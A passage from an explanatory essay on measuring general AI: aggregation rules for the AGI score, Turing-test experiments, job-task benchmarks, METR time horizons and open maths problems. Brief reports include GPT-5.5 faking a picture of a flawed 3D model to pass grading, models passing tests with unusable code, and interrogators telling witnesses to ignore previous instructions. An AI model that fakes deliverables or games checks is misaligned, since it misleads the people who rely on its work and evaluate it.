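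Some of the points are hard to defend. Planning, which takes up much of a shopkeeper's day, is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat. Visual processing includes generating a short video of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults can do without a camera. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. They also explain that 100 percent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten areas, which takes much more than a college degree. But they set that standard by judgement, without testing adults to see what they would score.

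There is also no newer official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relies on the 2025 figures. We can guess at part of an update. GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adaptation, and Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles in the same area. GPT-6.2 Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 that it would probably recover most of those three points, but that alone would raise the total only to about 60. Larger gains would have to come from memory, vision, hearing and speed, and the ARC results are little help in estimating those.

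### When a workaround counts as an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for something it can't do. A model with no memory of yesterday's conversation can reread all of it today, if its working memory is big enough. One that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. The researchers think these workarounds make a system look more general than it is, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and because a search tool doesn't let a system learn from its own experience.

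Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, instead covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as the ability to keep track of information over time, by any mechanism. For example, an assistant that writes notes to a file each evening and reads them the next morning has done the task if it reliably remembers what its user said.

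Burnell and colleagues have the better approach for measuring whether a machine can handle the problems people can, since people also use notes, such as diaries, to remember things. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that note-taking fails over several weeks, but a tester can check this by running the test for that long, without deciding whether the notes are real memory.

For the same reason, Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the tester learns only how well it searches. At a minimum, they say, the people tested for the human baseline must have the same tools as the machine. Krakauer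 compares testing a modern model without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience more broadly, instead of adapting CHC. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
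- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once. Processing speed is one of the areas in the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

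The protocol has three stages. First, the system takes many tasks that each target a particular ability. The tasks stay private, and an independent party audits them and the results. They vary in format and in how hard people find them, because a quirk in one kind of question can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability.

Next, a large, representative sample of adults, described in the opening section, does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This step provides the robust comparison with human performance that Burnell and colleagues find missing from both Chollet's work and the AGI score.

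Finally, the tester calculates the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. If it beat 480 of 600 people on attention, it is at the 80th percentile for attention. The ten percentiles make up the system's profile and are not combined into an overall score. A system below the median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but the top score is hard to estimate reliably.

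Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, partly because the tests don't exist yet. They found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other abilities are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind launched a contest alongside the framework, inviting outsiders to design tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered $200,000 in prizes. It took entries from March 17 to April 16 and promised results on June 1. zxsimon, who wrote *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, and a partner won a prize for a test of executive functions. They also entered a test of metacognition, which had initially interested zxsimon most.

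In November, Google DeepMind released another test, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Kelly also worked on the cognitive framework, but the announcement doesn't present the exam as part of it. The exam uses simple, everyday questions to test whether a model gets them right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A second contest offers 50,000 dollars to people who find simple tasks that the best models still fail. Testing models on simple tasks is a sensible way to investigate the elementary mistakes that Hassabis described, which an average over hard questions would hide.

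### Combining ten scores into one

A system's overall score depends heavily on the rule for combining its ten area scores. In the order of the table above, GPT-5's scores as fractions of full marks are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the plain mean, 0.57. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati considers a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

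$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where *s*ᵢ is the score in area *i*. With *p* = 1 this is the plain mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score of the ten.

Fourati doesn't settle on one value of *p*. The coherence-based measure is the average of all the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1:

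$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\, dp.$$

It scores GPT-4 at 7 percent and GPT-5 at 24 percent. Fourati used an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's plain mean was 58 percent, but the difference hardly matters.

The table shows how the rules treat GPT-5 and how they would treat it if only its long-term storage changed, rising from 0 to 30 percent. Fourati also considers this second case.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 percent for storage |
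|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 57% | 60% |
| Coherence-based measure | 24% | 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Worst area | 0% | 30% |

The plain mean is easy to check, and it rises whenever a system gets better at anything. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) argued for this kind of total in *I-athlon*. They wanted machines to compete in a series of events like the Olympic decathlon, whose winner often doesn't come first in any single event. Specialist systems could still enter and earn credit for what they do well. Each event would have four levels of human proficiency and a fifth for superhuman performance. They didn't want each event to test only one ability, because a builder could then combine narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one.

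A high average can hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for long-term storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores beside the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports Fourati's rules better than their own.

The geometric mean captures the idea that abilities depend on one another. A worker who reasons brilliantly but forgets every instruction overnight may get little done. However, the geometric mean is oddly sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1 percent, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39 percent.

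Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one in a million to keep the geometric mean from falling to zero, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16 percent. But nobody can measure an ability that finely, and the choice of floor matters. On the published scores, a floor of one in a thousand would give 31 percent. The coherence-based measure is less sensitive to the floor, but a floor of one in a hundred would still raise it to about 36 percent.

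Fourati's main evidence for the 24 percent is that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10 and 18 percent for two versions of the model. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 scores depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Leading models now score above 90 percent on them, so if matching ARC-AGI-2 showed that a measure of general intelligence was right, the measure would now have to score those models above 90 percent too.

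The strictest rule scores a system by its worst area. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the reasoning for it in *General intelligence test*. No system can do well in every possible environment, so Armstrong defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment. The tester should look outside the system's known strengths and not announce the test beforehand. If anything might come up, only a generally intelligent system can be expected to cope. Applied to the ten areas, this rule gives GPT-5 a score of zero because it can't remember what happened the day before.

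Scoring a system by its worst score suits the idea that a strong AI can handle the full range of problems people can. But commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that people behave stupidly in plenty of environments, and that nobody had defined "stupidly". Armstrong agreed that the idea wasn't yet well defined and said that general intelligence is a matter of degree. A worst-score rule also gives absurd results for people. Under either this rule or the geometric mean, a blind professor who scored zero for visual processing would score zero overall.

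Burnell and colleagues don't combine scores for the ten faculties into a total. But if a system counts as human-level only when it beats the human median on all ten, its weakest faculty determines the result. Most people would fail this test. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. They are positively correlated, so the real share is higher, but it can't exceed half.

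Every rule for combining the ten scores gives 100 percent to a system with full marks in every area, and to no other. The choice of rule therefore doesn't change what it takes to reach AGI under this definition, only how to describe the distance left. The ten scores are more useful for describing that distance than any average of them. The plain mean is the easiest total to interpret because it involves no hidden assumption about how weaknesses interact.

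The choice of areas can matter as much as the rule. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its areas from CHC, marks each 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the marks. It leaves out memory and speed because another part of the method covers them. Leaving memory and speed out of GPT-5's list would raise its plain mean from 57 to 77 percent.

### Do machine abilities rise together?

The rule for combining scores matters much less for people than for machines, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and their scores are more even. This correlation also lets psychologists estimate someone's general ability from a few hours of tests. If machine abilities were correlated in the same way, a good score on a few tests would be evidence of good scores on the rest.

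Krakauer tested this by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although companies had published fewer than half of the possible scores. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. On five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science, the first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the differences between 19 models, far above the 40 to 60 percent usual for people. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66 percent across 591 models and 12 tests. They thought the shared factor reflected acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems, and suggested calling it achievement instead of intelligence.

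Some of the 90 percent is only due to models improving over time. Models from 2025 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed this upward trend, the figure fell to 77 percent, still above the human range.

Krakauer also looked at each period separately, using the four benchmarks with the most data.

| Period | Models | Share that the first component explains |
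|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

This is the rise and fall in the title. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was taking the same approach, training bigger models on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before answering. Those models pulled ahead on hard mathematics and science but did not improve as much in other areas.

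The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the last drop is very weak. Krakauer checked the results against chance by shuffling the scores. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64 percent or more, and this would happen more often with only four models. Krakauer says the final period is too small to test. The fall from 92 to about 80 percent is more believable, although it compares only eight models with seven.

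Krakauer also finds that after removing the first component from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that, beneath the general factor, models gain one skill partly at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low remainders on others. The individual correlations are more informative than the average, and show that competition mathematics is still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

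All these benchmarks are text tests, the kind companies work hard to improve on. None of them tests hearing, vision or remembering something the next day, the areas where GPT-5 lost most of its points. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) covers a wider range of abilities by giving models tests with human norms. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory but below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. The scores were so close to the top and bottom of the human scale that the tests could hardly measure further progress, so the researchers built new ones that extend well beyond human ability.

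Machines' text-based abilities rise together, so a strong result in mathematics is some evidence about ability in science, but it is little evidence about memory or vision. Testers therefore can't replace a full profile with a short test the way psychologists sometimes can with people.

### Are human abilities the right categories?

CHC's categories come from how scores vary among people, who all have similar brains and bodies. Machines' abilities may not divide up the same way, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives several reasons not to assume that they do. A statistical factor shows that scores go together but not what mechanism produces them. Comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each. A human test also may not predict what a model will do. When researchers ranked language models by their answers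 to human psychological questionnaires, the ranking didn't match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions.

Category names can mislead. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, working memory was among the models' greatest strengths, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for it. GPT-5 got both points for text but only two of the eight for sounds, images and combinations. Saying that a model has good working memory therefore doesn't tell a tester which of these it can remember.

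Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities that fit none of the ten faculties. Some machines already perceive the world through laser scanning, and language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person does. Burnell and colleagues list this ability separately under perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

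Aguilera Briones offers the best defence of using human categories anyway. Psychologists settled the structure of CHC before the dispute about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop an area after seeing a favourite system fail it. This prevents the cherry-picking that undermined the claim that machines were already AGI because they beat adults at many tasks. The defence doesn't cover all of the AGI score, because its creators had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how many points to give each item. Aguilera Briones also notes that they don't specify whether a system must show an ability unprompted.

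The defence works for a definition that compares machines with people. A list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for whether a machine can do what people can, even if the machine's own abilities divide up quite differently. The list is a much weaker basis for predicting how a machine will perform. A person who scores well on reasoning and planning will probably cope with a new job, because in people those scores correlate with many untested abilities. Researchers would have to establish that link afresh for machines. Burnell and colleagues say that the link between each faculty and performance on real tasks still needs empirical work, and that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the work it will do.

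## Scoring open conversation and open-ended work

A conversation has no answer key, and neither does the small business in the opening section, so testers need another way to score them. Researchers have used human judges, comparisons with a professional's finished work, the time the same work takes a person and, where the problem allows it, programs that check the solution.

### Judges in free conversation

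For decades the best-known version of Turing's imitation game was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have since run a series of larger and better-controlled experiments.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a simplified game in which an interrogator exchanged typed messages with one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether the witness was a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen recruited players through social media and analysed 4,730 games. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of its games, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3.5, 22 percent for ELIZA and 66 percent for real people. An earlier version of the paper, based on fewer games, reported 41 percent for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-3.5, 27 for ELIZA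 and 63 for people. Jones and Bergen then ran a randomised version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), and got 54 percent for GPT-4, 22 for ELIZA and 67 for people.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. In 2023, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6 percent to 49.7 percent depending on the prompt. The most successful prompt told it to act young and sassy, type in lowercase with bad spelling, be poor at maths and not try very hard to seem human.

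These pass rates are hard to interpret because interrogators mistook a third of the real people for machines, and an interrogator who trusted everyone would pass every machine. In Turing's version, the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine, so random guessing gives the machine a 50 percent pass rate. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this design with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both chats on a split screen for up to five minutes. In a follow-up with 205 paid participants, every game lasted 15 minutes.

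The table shows how often interrogators judged each witness to be human. A "persona" prompt instructed the model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The plain prompt instructed it only to seem human in a Turing test and gave some background, such as recent news.

| Witness | One witness, 2023 | One witness, 2024 | Machine against person, 5 minutes | Machine against person, 15 minutes |
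|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | – | – | 21% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | – | – | 38% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | – | – | 36% | – |
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | – | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | – | – |

ELIZA's low score suggests that interrogators weren't merely guessing, since they would then have picked it as the human half the time. Some did pick ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

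Interrogators rarely tested intelligence in the sense Turing had in mind. In 61 percent of the five-minute games, they made small talk about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style, such as a typo. The most accurate interrogators used odd tactics, such as typing nonsense or ordering the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Interrogators also did well when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI would know.

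A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, so GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate means that interrogators detected a difference between it and people but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen explain that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and real people vary in this too. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models can seem human but are less able to work out for themselves what that takes. GPT-4.5's 36 percent win rate with the plain prompt may therefore be more informative about general ability, because working out what a situation calls for is a large part of handling an open-ended problem.

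Whether a machine passes also depends on the size of the experiment. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges in Finland were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed because the judges did no better than chance. However, 36 games are too few to rule out that such judges would be right two times in three, and a machine passes more easily under this rule when the experiment is smaller. Speech is still harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people judged spoken dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45 percent on the same task, and the best got 63 percent, so they couldn't replace the human judges.

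Human judges are fairly cheap in the Turing test. In the online experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant received $13.75 for eight rounds and judged four of them, so a verdict cost about $3.50. At that rate, about 150 verdicts, enough to estimate a machine's win rate to within about eight percentage points, cost roughly $500.

### Judges who set a task

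A judge can also ask the machine to make something. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues turned this objection into the Lovelace test. A program passes if it reliably produces something, such as a story, and its designers can't explain how. A large neural network might pass merely because its workings are hard to understand.

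Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test (2014) replaces the baffled designer with a judge. The judge names a type of artefact and a condition, such as a short story set in a lighthouse. If the machine succeeds, the judge asks again with more conditions, perhaps that the narrator is lying, and continues until the machine fails. A referee rules out demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The score is the average number of conditions the machine reaches,

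$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} n_i,$$

where *H* is the group of judges and *nᵢ* is the number reached with judge *i*. If three judges get to 4, 7 and 10 conditions, the score is 7.

The test is hard to prepare for, because a judge can combine conditions that nobody has combined before. But the judge only has to accept the result as a story that meets the conditions, so a dull story can score as well as a brilliant one. Scores from different groups of judges are also hard to compare, because a judge who starts with difficult conditions will stop the machine sooner.

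Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, wants judges to set work instead. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that imitating typing errors helped programs fool the Loebner judges, and that companies lower the standard for AGI to claim they are close to it. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

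Ng's proposal comes closer to the meaning of strong AI than the imitation game does. Developers can't train a system on a job that the judge hasn't invented yet, and a subject that forgets its training overnight will fail. But one judge with one job measures only ability at that job, and Ng doesn't specify how many judges are enough or how they should decide whether two performances are equally good. The test would also be expensive. Ten judges who each set three days of work would need thirty days of a professional's time for the comparison, plus their own time to design and watch the work.

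### Finished work against a professional's

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. Nilsson wanted engineers to build a general system that could learn jobs through education and training, as people do, rather than automate the jobs one at a time.

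Recent benchmarks test machines on tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Each consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. Professionals take seven hours on average to complete one. Another expert in the same occupation compares the machine's product with the professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the machine's work to be at least as good.

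On the 220 tasks that the experts graded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in October 2025, matching or beating the experts 47.6 percent of the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8 percent for GPT-5, 34.1 for o3 and 12.4 for GPT-4o. All four figures include ties, although TechRadar describes them as wins over the experts.

The graders care about appearance as well as correctness, as real clients do. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files had stray black squares. A prompt that told it to check its work, including by viewing its pages as images, removed the squares and helped raise its win rate by five points. The comparisons weren't completely blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes. Experts disagreed with one another in 29 percent of cases, so each score partly reflects the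 grader's taste.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. They include animations, product designs, architectural plans and video games, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the machine's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

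The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The projects it succeeded on were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its score by value would have been 1.2 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the machines' deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

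GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on Patwardhan and colleagues' tasks and 1.7 percent on the freelance projects. The gap comes largely from the work each test includes. Patwardhan and colleagues' tasks mostly end in documents that a model can write on its own from complete instructions, while the freelance projects often require a system to operate design software and check the result visually. An economic definition of AGI must therefore specify which work counts before anyone can say how close a machine is to meeting it.

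Both tests also leave out much of what a shopkeeper does. In each, somebody has already turned a messy situation into a clear brief, and the machine can't talk to the client. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. A system could get full marks on both tests without having to notice which problem was most urgent.

Scores have risen quickly since then. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent on the freelance projects in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Evaluators could mark Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model, but it would still have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed the other 22. OpenAI has moved to a second version of its own test, with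 longer projects from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this version, but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

Scores on open-ended work depend heavily on how partial success is counted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. A system could reach that figure without fully completing any task. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is much stricter. On its main measure, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches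 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Lawyers would probably agree with that rule, since one invented citation can ruin an otherwise good filing.

Marking finished work is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about a year of full-time expert work. Evaluators of the freelance projects averaged 11.4 minutes per evaluation, or about 137 hours for one system. Eleven minutes is long enough to reject a corrupted file but may be too short to find a subtle mistake in a building plan.

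Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the machines' work becomes more complex. They also rechecked the deliverables marked as successes, which helps prevent a few careless acceptances from inflating a low score.

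Machines aren't yet good substitutes for these graders. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, close to the experts' 71 percent agreement with one another. But on the freelance projects, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score, although it ranked the models correctly. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its shape, which current systems do poorly.

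### Task length in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something that doesn't depend on taste. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using about 170 tasks, most of them in software. It works like this:

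1. Collect tasks that a program can mark, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours.
2. Pay people with the relevant skills to do them, and record how long the successful ones take.
3. Run the AI system on every task, usually several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time. In its simplest form,

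$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a system produces these made-up results.

| Human time | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 | 27 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 32 | 24 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
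| 16 hours | 24 | 6 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time tasks get four times longer, the odds of success fall to a third. At four hours the odds would be 1 to 1, so the time horizon is four hours, although no task in the set takes that long. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the system can keep going, and the system may need only a few minutes on a four-hour task.

METR estimated a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months. In February 2026 METR's initial estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that its tasks were nearly too easy to measure such a system.

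The made-up results show why the estimate becomes so uncertain. Without the 16-hour tasks, the tester would have to extend the curve beyond the data. The first two rows alone still give a horizon of four hours. But if the system had, by luck, succeeded on 26 of the one-hour tasks instead of 24, the same calculation would give 16 hours.

A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. In the example, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person 42 minutes or less. How long a task takes a person depends on who does it, since a programmer who knows a piece of software can fix it much faster than a newcomer. Length is only one reason tasks are hard for machines. A person can glance at a drawing and see that a door is missing, while a system that writes excellent code may miss this.

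Another problem is that automatic marking rewards code that passes tests, whether or not anyone would want to use it. In a later study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the tests in 38 percent of attempts, but none of the submissions that METR's reviewers examined was ready to merge into the project without changes. Missing documentation and untidy code were typical faults. The time horizon is a good way to follow progress on well-defined software tasks, but a horizon of a day doesn't mean a system can replace an employee for a day.

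Most of the work comes before any machine takes the test. METR's first study used more than 800 timed human attempts, which took about 2,500 hours. After that, testing another system takes only computing power and some supervision. But stronger systems need longer tasks, and having three people each do thirty 40-hour tasks takes 3,600 hours of skilled work. Testers could estimate the times instead, but the scale would be less certain.

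### Problems that a machine can check

Some problems are very hard to solve but easy to mark. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of only four others. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this in 1966 with a counterexample:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Anyone can check a sum with pencil and paper. A tester can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean. Someone writes the claim and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The solver can use any method, and the marker doesn't have to judge it.

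This makes open questions in mathematics attractive as a test. A system can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, although it may have read one that specialists overlooked. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, two Epoch researchers and the mathematician Daniel Litt discuss FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research questions.

Machines have recently made rapid progress on such questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples like the one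 Lander and Parkin's computer found, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count of solved problems is strong evidence that AI can now do original mathematics at the highest level. It pools results from different models and from people working with them, so it is not a score for any one system. It also depends on how many problems were within reach, so a year with fewer solutions might mean only that the easier problems had run out.

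Open problems have no useful human baseline. The share of people who can solve one is zero, so Romero and colleagues' formula gives it no finite level. Nearly everyone would score zero on a test of such problems, including people who can run a business, raise children and learn a new job. Lander and Parkin's computer settled a famous question in the year ELIZA appeared, but it could do nothing without a program written for the purpose. Success on open problems shows great ability in one area, but a tester needs other evidence to conclude that the ability is general.

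Mathematicians also value more than correctness. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution was from "The Book", Paul Erdős's name for an imaginary volume containing the most beautiful proof of every theorem. A proof assistant such as Lean can't judge a proof's beauty. It checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people also have to check that this statement means the same as the original question.

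Checking a finished formal proof usually takes a computer minutes or hours and costs little. Most of the money goes to finding the proof and translating it into formal language, and a failed attempt can cost as much as a successful one. Each problem can test discovery only once, because any later system may have read the published solution.

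## Building a graded scale from narrow to strong AI

Win rates, time horizons and counts of solved problems each measure performance on one kind of work. A graded scale should place all systems, from a pocket calculator to a strong AI, in a sensible order. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI describes each level in words and leaves people to judge where a system belongs. ADeLe, a newer method, rates how demanding each test question is and uses a system's answers to work out how demanding a question it can handle.

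### What a scale must capture

A scale has to measure both depth, meaning how well a system performs, and breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task. In *Position*, the paper that introduced Levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reply that this isn't enough if a model's code or maths isn't reliably correct. A scale that measured only breadth would rank a model that gets everything slightly wrong alongside one that gets everything right. Stockfish, a chess program that no person can beat, would rank above every human if the scale measured only depth.

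Some of the tasks must also be new to the system, or a program with a huge memory and no ability to learn could reach the top of the scale.

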